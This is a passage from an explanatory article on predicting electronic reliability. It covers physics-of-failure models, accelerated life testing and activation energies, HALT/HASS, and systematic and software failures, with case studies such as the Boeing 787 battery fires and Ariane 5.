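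Engineers don't all use this formula. Lindsey reports that JEDEC, which sets standards for the semiconductor industry, adopted it in two documents over two rival formulas. FIDES, a European handbook, contains terms of the Norris-Landzberg kind. The commercial design program Sherlock uses a different formula, based on stress and strain. Two engineers who agree on the mechanism, materials and loads could therefore still predict different lifetimes.

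### Insulators, moisture and radiation

The insulating layer in a transistor gradually traps electric charge, which lets current leak through. Lindsey notes that a memory cell can stop working because its transistor leaks too much, even though the transistor still switches. Later, the insulator may break down completely and destroy the transistor. The engineer has to decide which of these events counts as a failure before calculating a lifetime. The lifetime depends on voltage and temperature, as it does for the insulation in a capacitor.

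Engineers can also use the effect of voltage to get early warning of failure. Electronics Cooling describes a small test cell, built into a chip, whose insulator runs at a higher voltage than the rest of the chip. When the cell fails, they can use the extra voltage to estimate how much of the main circuit's life has gone.

For moisture, engineers often use a model that Peck published in 1986:

life = A × (relative humidity)^(−n) × exp(E/kT)

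If n is 3, a part at 50% relative humidity lasts about five times as long as one at 85% and the same temperature. Peck's model was for chips in plastic packages, which had begun to replace sealed ceramic ones. Most chips then had aluminium conductors, which were very sensitive to moisture. Many newer chips have copper conductors, so the old constants may not apply to them.

Physical models of radiation failures can predict a constant failure rate instead of wear-out. A single high-energy particle can change a stored bit or destroy a part, and it is no more likely to hit an old part than a new one. The rate of these failures therefore stays constant as long as the radiation and operating conditions do. Radiation also does slow, cumulative damage to chips, which causes failures at a rate that rises with age.

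### From many mechanisms to one prediction

Several kinds of load often drive a single failure mechanism, and Miner's rule adds up the damage they do. If a joint would survive Nᵢ cycles of type i and goes through nᵢ of them, it uses up nᵢ/Nᵢ of its life, and it fails when the total reaches 1. Suppose the board above also goes through one 0 to 100 °C cycle a month, at the same speed as in the test. Each year it uses up 365/6,300 of its life in daily cycles and 12/2,000 in monthly ones, so its life falls from 17 years to just under 16. Miner's rule assumes that the order of the loads makes no difference, but Lindsey notes that in experiments life depends on whether the heavy loads come before or after the light ones.

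If failure mechanisms are independent, a component's chances of surviving each one multiply and the failure rates add, as they do for independent parts. Lindsey gives the example of a component with a 20% chance of failing during a mission from ordinary causes and a 70% chance of failing from radiation. Its chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, so its chance of failure is 76%.

A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, can extend this calculation to a whole aircraft. The National Academies describe software from a project funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that links models of failure mechanisms to fault trees when failure records are missing or too few.

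#### When mechanisms affect each other

Independence is often a poor assumption. In Lindsey's example, the true chance of failure could be as low as 70%, if every component that would fail from ordinary causes would also fail from radiation, or as high as 90%, if none would fail from both. For rare failures, this range is narrow in absolute terms, but dependence matters much more when a system has backup units. Two units that each have a 1% chance of failing will both fail in 1 case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but in as many as 1 in 100 if the same loads break both. Keeping a spare switched off may not protect it from cumulative radiation damage, because the damage builds up even when the unit is off.

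These ranges assume that the engineer has the right probability for each mechanism, which may also be untrue when one mechanism speeds up another. Bending can crack a ceramic capacitor without stopping it from working. But if moisture then gets into the crack, metal can migrate along the damp surface and short the capacitor, which Lindsey describes as a common failure. A model of migration in an undamaged capacitor would miss this. The engineer would need to know how often and how early capacitors crack, and how much faster the cracked ones fail. Tests of one mechanism at a time don't provide that information.

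Lindsey recommends fault trees and conditional probabilities for mechanisms that depend on each other. But the formulas given for this case multiply the separate probabilities of two events to get the probability that both happen, which is correct only if the events are independent. The engineer still has to find the conditional probabilities elsewhere.

If a handbook failure rate already includes failures from heat, adding a separate physical prediction for those failures counts them twice.

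### Loads, dimensions and unlisted mechanisms

Small errors in the inputs can produce large errors in the result. For the conductor above, an operating temperature of 90 °C instead of 85 °C would cut the median life by 27%, and a designer may not know the temperature inside a closed box to within 5 °C before it is built. If the conductor were 10% narrower than its drawing, the higher current density would cut its life by about 19%, even before any extra heating.

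Dimensions can be even harder to get. A company that buys a chip usually can't measure the conductors inside it, and the chipmaker may keep their dimensions secret, as manufacturers did with the data that analysts wanted for MIL-HDBK-217. For a solder joint, one important dimension that isn't on a parts list is the thickness of the layer of metal compounds that forms where solder meets copper. IEEE Toronto notes that this layer affects how well the joint withstands heat.

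NASA deals with this kind of uncertainty in metal structures by assuming that a part already contains a crack of the smallest size that an inspection can reliably detect. Its engineers then calculate whether the crack would grow to a dangerous size within four times the planned number of load cycles. This is a sensible way to decide whether a part is safe to fly, but it deliberately underestimates life, so it would be a poor way to forecast how many parts will fail.

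Some mechanisms also have no ready-made model. Lindsey's handbook lists the analysis techniques for creep, sound, fluid flow, electromagnetic effects and chemical changes in batteries only as "TBD" (to be determined).

The most serious gap is an omitted mechanism, because the calculation then gives it a failure rate of zero. One example is tin whiskers, thin metal filaments that grow out of tin plating and can short neighbouring conductors. *Using Physics of Failure to Predict System Level Reliability for Avionic Electronics* cites a US Government Accountability Office report that ranks them among the leading types of failure, along with broken wire bonds and faults in circuit boards. Yet when an aerospace research group assessed eight prediction methods in a project that began in 2011, seven scored 0 or 1 for covering the risk of whiskers, on a scale where the best methods scored 9 for some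 features. Bechtold and colleagues, who reproduce the scores, include Sherlock among the seven, so even a physics-based program can leave out a well-known mechanism.

A chip resistor can fail in its body as well as in the solder beneath it, so an engineer who models only the solder would not predict a crack in the body. NASA's engineering and safety centre covered body cracking in *TB 26-10 Printed Circuit Board Assembly Chip Resistor Body Cracking*, published in November 2026.

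### Testing the models against failures

In the most impressive result that Electronics Cooling reports, engineers predicted the life of a circuit board under the bonnet of a car to within 8% of its actual life. The board carried eight components, and the car was driven normally around Washington, DC. The engineers identified solder fatigue as the main failure mechanism and used sensor readings of temperature and vibration to keep updating their estimate of the damage. This supports the fatigue model when the loads are known. But as with the helicopter gear, the engineers could update their estimate during use, which a designer can't do before the car exists.

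Other cases in the same article are forecasts that were never fully tested. One group estimated in 2002 that electronics in the space shuttle's robotic arm would last another 20 years. In 2007, another group expected no electrical failure in the shuttle boosters' circuit cards for at least 40 more missions. The last shuttle flew in 2011, before either forecast period had ended.

In a 2016 report for the FAA, Bechtold and colleagues found no consistent practice for checking such models across industry, academia and government. Even the term "validation" had different meanings. Under DO-254, a standard for aircraft electronics, it means ensuring that hardware requirements are correct and complete. For the Department of Defense, validating a model means determining how accurately it represents the real world. A supplier could therefore describe its work as validated without ever having compared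 a prediction with a failure.

The group proposed common definitions based on the Department's. Verification checks that a model does what its developer intended, for example that the software contains the right equation. Calibration adjusts the constants to fit published or test data. Validation compares the model with reality, and someone independent of the developer should do it.

Keeping calibration and validation separate is important for models with fitted constants. If an engineer fits n and E to twenty test results and then finds that Black's equation reproduces them, this shows only that the curve is flexible enough to fit those results. Bechtold and colleagues call this circular validation. They also warn that constants can fit the data well without having any physical meaning, in which case there is little reason to trust the model outside the range of the tests. The physical model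 would then have much the same weakness as a handbook's regression.

Independent field data would solve this problem, but they are hard to collect. Someone has to trace each failure to a particular part and find out what temperature, voltage and vibration that part experienced, which may vary with its position in the aircraft. Bechtold and colleagues found that companies had little business reason to share such data. By the time enough failures have accumulated, the chip may be out of production.

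The scores from the 2011 project suggest that physical methods were somewhat better validated than MIL-HDBK-217F but still needed much more validation. Sherlock and the University of Maryland's program each scored 6 for having validated models, while the handbook scored 3. For reproducible results, each physical program scored 5 and the handbook scored 8, presumably because the handbook leaves its users fewer choices. These scores are experts' opinions, not measurements, and the Maryland centre that develops one of the programs helped with the project.

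Work on chips continued under the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), the research cooperative behind these projects. Hillman and Wyrwas's *Physics-of-Failure Approach to Integrated Circuit Reliability* describes models funded by Boeing, GE, NASA and others. The models had not yet been validated for chips with 45-nanometre features, though several companies had said they were willing to help with test components and field failure data. AVSI's *Semiconductor Reliability* describes a later project that made models from AVSI's earlier work easier to use by putting them in a simple spreadsheet. In June 2015 AVSI started another project, partly to calibrate and validate the models for chip packages.

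In a 2024 handbook, Lindsey asks analysts to confirm that their results are plausible and cover the whole situation of interest. This standard is much easier to meet than a comparison with field failures.

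## Accelerated life tests and the step from test to normal use

In an accelerated life test, engineers run parts hotter, at a higher voltage or more often than normal so that they fail sooner. They then use an acceleration factor to convert test hours into hours of normal use.

Physics-of-failure methods and empirical handbooks both depend on accelerated life tests, which supply most of the constants in physical models and some of the data behind MIL-HDBK-217. Engineers often have no time for any other kind of test. In *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, Escobar and Meeker (2006) give the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years.

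### How to calculate an acceleration factor

The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. One washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, the acceleration factor is 14 and the median life falls to about ten months. This assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace, which isn't true of every product. A toaster that never cools down between slices may fail after fewer cycles. Escobar and Meeker report that some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overestimate their life.

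Many electronic parts already run all the time, so engineers raise the temperature instead and calculate the factor from the Arrhenius equation. For this they need the activation energy, which they can measure by testing at two temperatures. Suppose half the chips in a test fail by 2,000 hours at 125 °C and by 500 hours at 150 °C. Then

E = k × ln(2,000/500) / (1/398.15 − 1/423.15) = 0.81 eV

The acceleration factor between 55 °C and 125 °C is 149, which gives a median life of 34 years at 55 °C. With only a few dozen chips, though, the median at 150 °C could easily have been 400 or 625 hours. A median of 400 hours would raise the activation energy to 0.93 eV and the predicted life to 76 years, while 625 hours would lower them to 0.68 eV and 15 years.

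### A chip test with no failures

Often no chip fails, and the engineer can't estimate an activation energy at all. In the standard test of the semiconductor industry body JEDEC, which Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, explains for NASA, a manufacturer takes 77 chips from each of three production lots and runs them for 1,000 hours without a failure. The 231 chips accumulate 231,000 device-hours, usually at 125 °C. If the failure rate is constant, its upper limit at 60% confidence is

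−ln(1 − 0.60)/231,000 = 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 3,967 FIT

This is the limit at 125 °C. To get the limit for use at 55 °C, the engineer divides it by the acceleration factor. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the factor is

exp[(0.7/k)(1/328.15 − 1/398.15)] = 78

and the limit falls to 51 FIT. The chipmaker Analog Devices uses the same activation energy and temperatures in *Details of Reliability Calculations*, and its factor of 77 differs only by rounding.

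The table repeats the calculation with two other activation energies.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time at 55 °C that the test stands for | Upper limit, 60% confidence | Upper limit, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 177 FIT | 445 FIT |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 51 FIT | 128 FIT |
| 0.9 eV | 269 | 31 years | 15 FIT | 37 FIT |

The same 231 chips can therefore support limits that differ by a factor of twelve, and the test doesn't help the engineer choose between them. The confidence level matters less, though 60% is a weak standard. If the true rate were exactly 51 FIT and the activation energy 0.7 eV, 40% of such tests would still end without a failure.

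Testing more chips lowers the limit but does not reduce this uncertainty. Nexperia, another chipmaker, publishes a failure rate of 1.97 FIT for one of its manufacturing processes. It tested 2,160 parts for 1,000 hours at 150 °C without a failure, then calculated the rate at 60% confidence for use at 55 °C, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. With 0.5 eV, the same test would give nearly 10 FIT.

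The activation energy also determines how many chips a test needs. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 90% confidence, that 99% of its chips would survive ten years at 55 °C. If none fail in 1,000 hours at 125 °C, about 260 chips are enough at 0.7 eV, but about 3,100 are needed at 0.3 eV, the value behind Chen's example. (Chen's table gives 7,178 for this case, which is the number for a test in which two chips fail.)

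Chen notes that these limits are also safe if the failure rate falls with age, but not if it rises. At 0.7 eV, no chip in the test ran for more than the equivalent of 8.9 years, so chips that all wore out at 12 years would have passed. JEDEC cautions that the test does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime required for a particular use.

White and Bernstein (2008), in *Microelectronics Reliability*, a handbook from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argue that manufacturers keep the stress low enough to ensure that nothing fails, which leaves them with little statistical information. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to want a test with no failures, but a test harsh enough to cause them would require extrapolating even further to normal use.

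Escobar and Meeker quote Evans, who wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". A factor of 78 is too large by this standard. For a factor of 10 at 0.7 eV, the manufacturer would have to test at about 89 °C, and a test of 231 chips with no failures would then give a limit of nearly 400 FIT.

### Published activation energies

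An engineer with no failures to analyse usually takes the activation energy from earlier work. Pandian and colleagues collected published values for individual failure mechanisms in chips. The last column below shows the acceleration factors between 55 °C and 125 °C, calculated from their lowest and highest values.

| Failure mechanism | Published activation energies | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
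| Corrosion of metal | 0.3 to 0.9 eV | 6 to 269 |
| Migration of metal in conductors | 1.0 to 2.3 eV | 500 to 1.6 million |
| Contamination by charged atoms | 0.6 to 1.4 eV | 42 to 6,000 |
| Gradual breakdown of an insulator | 0.3 to 2.0 eV | 6 to 250,000 |
| Growth of gold-aluminium compounds at wire bonds | 0.5 to 2.0 eV | 22 to 250,000 |

Some of this spread probably comes from real differences between materials and manufacturing processes, and some from errors in small experiments. An engineer who knows the failure mechanism still needs an activation energy for the same materials. The usual 0.7 eV is a compromise. It is lower than every published value for metal migration in this table, so it would overstate the failure rate in cooler use for a chip that fails mainly by metal migration. It would understate the rate by a factor of 12 for a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.3 eV.

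### When a chip can fail in several ways

A chip that can fail through several mechanisms has more than one activation energy. White and Bernstein simulated a chip with four mechanisms and took the activation energies from published results. One of them is negative because hot-carrier damage, in which fast electrons harm a transistor's insulating layer, gets worse as the chip gets colder.

They assumed that each mechanism causes a quarter of the failures at 75 °C and 1.3 volts. At the same voltage, the Arrhenius equation gives the shares at the other temperatures in the table.

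| Mechanism | Activation energy | Share of failures at 50 °C | At 75 °C | At 125 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromigration | 1.2 eV | 2% | 25% | 86% |
| Hot-carrier damage | −0.2 eV | 75% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Insulator breakdown | 0.7 eV | 7% | 25% | 11% |
| Drift in the transistor's switching voltage | 0.4 eV | 16% | 25% | 3% |

Engineers who tested this chip at 125 °C would see mostly electromigration, which hardly matters at 50 °C. In White and Bernstein's simulation, at the slightly higher voltage of 1.43 volts, tests at 115 °C and 125 °C give an apparent activation energy of 1.0 eV. The failure rate predicted from this value for 50 °C is one-fourteenth of the true rate. Extrapolating from a higher voltage as well lowers the prediction to one-twentieth of the true rate.

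If independent mechanisms each follow the Arrhenius equation, extrapolating from hot tests with a single activation energy always overestimates the chip's reliability in cooler use. The mechanisms that depend least on heat cause a growing share of failures as the temperature falls, and a hot test produces few of those failures. The size of the error is less certain, because the equal shares at 75 °C are an assumption and the figures come from a simulation.

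White and Bernstein recommend a separate test for each failure mechanism. A cold chip at high voltage would show hot-carrier damage, and a hot one at low voltage would show electromigration. This would cost more than the standard test, but the manufacturer could extrapolate each mechanism with its own constants. Their advice also explains why *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (Meeker and two colleagues, 2013) lists accelerated life tests of whole systems among the common mistakes. A system has many more mechanisms than a chip, and no single acceleration factor will fit them all.

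A harsh test can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of electromagnet insulation at five electric fields from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, when the design called for 50. Failures at the highest field did not fit the pattern at the other four, probably because the insulation overheated, so the analysts left them out. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new failure mode appeared at the highest temperature and current. Engineers first included those results and got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

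These analysts noticed the problem because they had tested at several stress levels. With only one level, they would have had to examine the failed parts to check that the mechanism was the right one.

### When engineers fit the wrong law

Even with only one mechanism, two formulas can both fit the test results and give very different lives in normal use. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, engineers tested metal springs by compressing them repeatedly, stopping after 5 million cycles, to estimate when 10% would fail under the much smaller compression of normal use. The estimate was 900 million cycles if life depended on the logarithm of the compression, but 84 million if it depended on the compression itself. The test results favoured the logarithm but could not rule out the alternative.

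The target of 500 million cycles lay between the two estimates. Escobar and Meeker nevertheless write that the spring would miss the target under either law, presumably because they judged by the lower end of the confidence interval. The engineers' experience with similar springs also favoured the logarithm, but a cautious designer could plan for the shorter life.

Researchers had a longer dispute about the thin insulating layers in transistors. In one model, the logarithm of the insulator's life falls linearly with the electric field, E, and in the other it rises linearly with 1/E. Both models can exactly fit a pair of test results such as a life of 100 hours at 10 megavolts per centimetre and 1 hour at 12.

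| Electric field (megavolts per centimetre) | Life if its logarithm depends on E | Life if its logarithm depends on 1/E |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (test) | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 11 (test) | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 10 (test) | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 7 (use) | 11 years | 1,600 years |

A third test at 11 would hardly help, because the lifetimes of individual insulators vary by much more than the difference between 8 and 10 hours. Only tests near normal use could show which law is right, and those take years. *Field Acceleration for Oxide Breakdown* (2000) reports that newer data at low voltages roughly followed the first law, which led to very pessimistic forecasts of how long insulators would last.

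A more complicated formula can make extrapolation worse. In another analysis of light-emitting diodes, engineers added a term for the combined effect of temperature and current, which improved the fit at the harsh test conditions. When they extrapolated to normal use, the formula predicted a shorter life than in the test. Escobar and Meeker recommend using simple models of the right shape and varying the assumptions to see how much the answer changes. They also warn that test data can usually reveal only a model's most serious faults, and rarely any faults in how it describes conditions near normal use.

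In *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned that these extrapolations raise "serious concerns". In their later review, they still consider accelerated tests useful if a physical model or long experience with similar products supports the extrapolation.

### Loads that the test leaves out

The 231-chip test does not include temperature swings or damp air, so it provides almost no information about solder fatigue or corrosion. The limit of 51 FIT covers only the failure mechanisms that heat and voltage would bring out in 1,000 hours.

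Sometimes a higher load even hides the failure. Porter, in *Wrong Method*, describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well when hotter or colder, so a test at any other fixed temperature would have missed the problem. Porter recommends applying all the loads together and varying them at random, because the most common warranty problem is a failure that nobody expected. Random combinations find such failures well, but they make it hard to calculate an acceleration factor.

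Time when the product is switched off can matter too. Meeker and colleagues list ignoring this idle time as a mistake in tests that speed up use. The washing-machine bearing, for example, sits wet between loads for most of its 12 years. A ten-month test includes far less of that time, so if the bearing also rusts while idle, multiplying by 14 would overestimate its life.

The opposite problem occurs in products that never switch off. *"Always-On" BMS Electronics Needs a New Approach to Reliability Validation* (Goldberg, 2026) introduces a white paper from the Global Electronics Association that calls for tests that better represent how battery management circuits are used.

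### Highly accelerated tests

Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) is a different kind of test, despite its name. Its purpose is to find a design's weak points, and it does not produce an estimate of life. Electronic Design's *MIL-HDBK-217 vs. HALT/HASS* describes the procedure:

1. Raise the stress in steps until the product fails.
2. Make a temporary repair.
3. Raise the stress further until something else fails, and repair that.
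4. Continue until the product reaches its fundamental limits.

The engineers record the operating limit, beyond which the product stops working properly, and the destruct limit, beyond which it suffers permanent damage. Manufacturers then use these limits in highly accelerated stress screening (HASS) of products on the production line. The first stage, usually run at stresses between the two limits, turns hidden defects into visible ones, and a milder second stage detects them.

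Engineers can't convert the results of HALT into a failure rate, because the stress keeps changing, several loads may act at once, and each repair alters the product. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to use such a test to predict how a product will perform in normal use, because the engineers will also change the design or the manufacturing process in response to what they find.

Electronic Design argues that HALT and HASS can remove causes of failure that a handbook doesn't cover. Its example is a mobile-radio board with 338 components. The MIL-HDBK-217 prediction was 1.93 failures per million hours, but the board failed 19 times in 4.4 million hours of service, a rate of 4.27 per million hours. Some of the extra failures may well have come from weaknesses that HALT would have exposed, but the example doesn't show how many because it doesn't include a HALT test of the board.

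Engineers also have to decide which failures found in testing are worth fixing. Escobar and Meeker cite the case of a company that made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that would never have occurred in actual use. To avoid this, engineers need to find the mechanism behind each failure and work out whether normal loads could cause it.

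## Failures caused by design, manufacture and software

A parts list does not show whether the designer connected the parts correctly. MIL-HDBK-217 gives the same failure rate to two boards that use the same chips under the same conditions, even if one has a timing mistake that makes it freeze once a week.

A systematic failure comes from a fault in design, manufacture or software, which every copy of the product may share. Replacing a unit that has a design fault with an identical unit therefore does not remove the fault. If a good transistor fails at random after three years, however, a new one of the same type repairs the equipment, and the failure is little evidence about the condition of the transistor next to it.

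Systematic failures can occur at irregular times. Electronics Cooling describes a batch of radio-frequency amplifiers at Westinghouse in which repeated warming and cooling rubbed a wire against the package. Eventually the wire's insulation wore through and the amplifier shorted. Such wires could wear through at different ages, so the failures might look unrelated in a repair log. The remedy was a better design, better quality or inspection, rather than spare amplifiers.

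Handbook rates probably include some failures caused by design mistakes, because the records behind them count parts that badly designed circuits destroyed. But the rates average the effects of mistakes in other designs, so they give no information about a mistake in a new one. Some later handbooks try to account for such causes by scoring a manufacturer's processes, as Peter and colleagues describe.

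### How many failures come from parts

Peter and colleagues reproduce two breakdowns of the causes of failure in electronic systems, one from Denson (1998) and one from Pecht and Nash (1994). Neither adds up to 100%. Nicholls's *A Recommendation for Specifying Better DoD System Reliability Requirements* (2012) gives a fuller breakdown from a study of about 200 electronic systems on nine types of US military aircraft.

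| Cause | Pecht and Nash, 1994 | Denson, 1998 | Nicholls, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Design | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Manufacturing | 18% | 15% | 15% |
| Damage from outside, including by operators and maintainers | not given | 12% | 12% |
| Other | 17% | 22% | wear-out 9%, software 9%, management 4% |
| No defect found | not given | not given | 20% |
| Total | 72% | 80% | 100% |

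Nicholls does not mention Denson, but their figures agree in every row they share, and Nicholls's figures for wear-out, software and management add up to Denson's 22% for "other". The 20% missing from Denson's column is therefore almost certainly equipment in which repairers found no defect. The 28% missing from the Pecht and Nash column remains unexplained.

In the 2012 breakdown, "parts" covers only random part failures, and wear-out is a separate category. Together the two categories make up 31% of all failures, or 39% excluding cases where no defect was found. Some of those cases may have been real failures, possibly including software and timing faults, that did not recur on the test bench.

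Nicholls uses the breakdown to defend prediction methods. If a contract asks for an MTBF of 100 hours and the designers count only hardware failures, the hardware can meet the target exactly while the user sees a failure every 31 hours. The fault would then lie in the requirement rather than the prediction. This could explain a threefold gap between prediction and service, but not the largest shortfalls in the Army survey or the many products that did better than predicted. An engineer also cannot correct a new prediction by dividing the MTBF by three, because the next design may have far more or far fewer mistakes than the average.

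#### Aircraft electronics from 1971 to 1990

The share of failures due to parts seems to have fallen over time. *Are Components Still the Major Problem* (Pecht and Ramappan, 1992) collected about 20 years of field failure data on electronic systems and devices. According to Peter and colleagues, this review found that even in 1971, parts caused only about half of the failures in certain aircraft systems. A similar analysis in 1990 of aircraft systems in service for two to eight years found the share almost negligible.

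The share of failures caused by parts can fall because parts have improved, even if designs have not got worse. Suppose a radar has 100 failures per million hours, half of them caused by parts. If the parts become ten times as reliable and nothing else changes, the radar has 55 failures per million hours, and parts cause 5 of them. A prediction made by adding up part failure rates would then cover only 9% of the radar's failures, down from half.

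"Almost negligible" is hard to reconcile with the 16% and 22% in the later breakdowns. The equipment differed, and the analysts may also have classified failures differently. Pecht and Ramappan discuss confusion over how to define a failure's mechanism, its site and the stage at which it arose. A burnt-out transistor could count as a part failure, as a design failure if the designer chose the wrong transistor, or as outside damage if an installer overloaded it. Electronics Cooling reports that suppliers often found it cheaper to replace a failed circuit card than to find out why it had failed. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but in all of these sources parts account for half of the failures or less.

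Rockets show a similar pattern. Williams, Ross and Nieberding found in *Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems Predicated on Human Causal Factors* that the main root causes of past launch-vehicle failures were human errors of various kinds rather than unreliable components. They used these records to build a method for predicting how likely vehicles that had not yet flown were to fail. Past records can therefore also be used to predict failures from human error, although the prediction still assumes that the next project will resemble earlier ones.

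### Why backup units don't help

Engineers often protect a system against the failure of its parts by adding identical backup units. Suppose each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission, and the mission is lost only if every computer fails. In the table's middle column, the computers fail independently, while in the last column, 5% of each computer's failures come from a shared fault that stops all of them at once.

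| Computers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

With two computers, the shared fault contributes 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, to the failure probability, and independent failures add less than 1 in a million. The third computer removes most of what independent failures add but doesn't reduce the shared fault. Better parts wouldn't help much either, because cutting each computer's independent failures by a factor of ten would lower the two-computer system's failure probability by less than 2%.

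Systematic failures matter most in systems that rely on backup units for safety. An engineer who adds up part rates and then multiplies the results for the backup units would predict 1 in a billion for the three computers, which is too low by a factor of 50,000 because it ignores the fault they share. For a single computer, ignoring the same fault would make the prediction too low by only 5%.

Backup units with different designs are a partial remedy. They cost more, and two teams working from the same mistaken specification can still build in the same fault.

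### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 airliner, first delivered in 2011, carried two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. The main battery powered selected equipment, and the other started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The Japanese company GS Yuasa made the batteries for Thales, which designed this part of the electrical system under contract to Boeing.

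Before the aircraft could enter service, Boeing had to assess what would happen if parts of the electrical system failed. It predicted that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a later battery fire, gives this prediction.

On 7 January 2013 a Japan Airlines 787 with only 169 flight hours was parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. After the passengers and crew had left, cleaners found smoke in the cabin, and a mechanic saw flames at the front of the auxiliary power unit's battery in the rear equipment bay. Firefighters removed the battery about 80 minutes after the first call, and one received a minor burn. Nine days later the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency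 landing at Takamatsu in Japan. Cells had vented in both batteries. The FAA then grounded the US fleet.

The 787s in service had flown less than 52,000 hours in total. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000, or about 1 in 19,000 if Boeing's figure applied to each battery separately. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events give only a rough estimate, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is more than 40 times the predicted rate.

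In its assessment, Boeing also wrongly assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, without fire. In Boston the first cell overheated uncontrollably, and the heat spread to the other seven. The NTSB found that Boeing had not explicitly stated or justified this assumption, or considered what would happen if it was false. GS Yuasa had not tested the battery under the most severe conditions possible in service, and the battery it tested differed from the final design. The FAA did not recognize that heat could spread from cell to cell, so it did not require a test for this.

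Investigators also visited the factory and found that welding produced loose debris and that inspectors could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside a finished cell. Either defect could cause a short circuit. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was an internal short circuit that spread to the neighbouring cells. It attributed the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of such a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this omission.

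A more accurate failure rate for single cells would have corrected the first error but not the second. Whether one hot cell ignites the next depends on the battery's layout, which was the same in every unit. A physical model of heat flow could have predicted the spread, but only if an engineer had thought to check for it.

Boeing changed the battery's design and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. These changes were partly meant to make failures less dangerous, however often they occurred. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes another battery event in January 2014, when a technician preparing a Japan Airlines 787 for departure from Narita saw white smoke coming from under the fuselage, which is consistent with the new duct venting smoke as intended.

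### How software fails

Software does not wear out. A program with a fault gives the wrong result every time certain inputs occur, but those inputs may occur at random times. A software failure therefore requires both a fault already in the program and an input that triggers it.

Suppose a payment program fails whenever a payment exceeds a million dollars. If it handles r payments per hour and each has a chance p of being that large, its failure rate is r × p. At a bank for private customers, 200 payments arrive each hour and one in 100,000 exceeds a million dollars, so the program fails every 500 hours on average. At a bank for large companies that handles the same number of payments, one in 500 is that large, so the program fails every two and a half hours on average.

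A program has a failure rate only for a stated operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions it encounters and how often each occurs. Neither figure therefore applies to the program in general. The profile also affects whether testing finds the fault. A tester who tried 10,000 payments typical of the private bank would have less than a 10% chance of finding it, while 10,000 typical of the corporate bank would include about 20 failures.

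If the large payments that trigger a failure arrive independently and at a steady rate, the time to failure follows the exponential law. A constant failure rate can therefore suit a program better than it suits a solder joint, as long as nobody changes the program or its use. Some triggers aren't random. For example, every copy of a program that mishandles 29 February will work for years and then fail on the same day.

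The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the program allowed for it. The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same program and had already shut down for the same reason.

### IEC 61508

The safety standard IEC 61508 treats random and systematic failures differently. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. It covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. The developers first decide how much the system must reduce the risk, which determines which of four safety integrity levels applies. For systems that work continuously, each level sets a range for the rate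 of dangerous failures.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |

Developers show by calculation that random hardware failures meet the target. They add up part failure rates, which may come from a handbook, and allow for backup units and for faults that the system detects itself. The calculation includes a share of hardware failures that affect several units at once, like the 5% above. An annex gives a scoring method for estimating this share, with results from 0.5% to 10%.

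For systematic failures, the standard prescribes development practices instead of a calculation, and the practices get stricter with each level. At levels 1 and 2, for example, it recommends tests that exercise every branch of a program, and at levels 3 and 4 it highly recommends them. Developers have to justify omitting a highly recommended practice. The standard treats random and systematic failures differently because engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures reasonably well from data, but can't do the same for mistakes that nobody has found yet.

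One objection is that the calculated rate covers hardware failures only, and a reader who sees no other figure may take it for the failure rate of the whole system. If hardware accounted for 31% of dangerous failures, as it did for all failures in the military aircraft systems, a system whose hardware just met its target would fail dangerously about three times as often as the target allows. The real share in safety systems may be quite different, since their developers follow stricter practices than most.

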